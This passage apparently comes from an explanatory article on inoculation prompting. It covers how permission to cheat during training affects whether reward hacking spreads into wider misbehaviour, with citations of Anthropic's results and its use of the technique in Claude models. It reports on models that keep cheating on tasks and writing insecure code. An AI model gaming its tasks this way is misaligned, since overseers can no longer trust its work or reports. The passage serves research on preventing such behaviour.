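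*Alex Mallen's Shortform* also points out that general permission to misbehave worked in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while supervised fine-tuning needed a precise description of the cheating. One likely reason is that, in reinforcement learning, the model produces its attempts under the same prompt it trains on, so the prompt already allowed for any cheating it learns from. A fixed data set may contain kinds of cheating that a general prompt would never elicit.

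Inoculation doesn't always protect this well. Africa and Holmes cite a 2026 workshop paper by Wong and colleagues in which it only partly protected against cheating itself during reinforcement learning. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 75% to 90%, which refers to the spread of misbehaviour beyond the cheating. A model can keep cheating on its tasks without becoming harmful elsewhere, much as Tan and colleagues' models kept writing insecure code.

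Anthropic has since used inoculation in training its commercial models. Africa and Holmes, citing the company's risk reports from February and April 2026, say it used the technique in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure against the spread of misbehaviour in Claude Mythos Preview.
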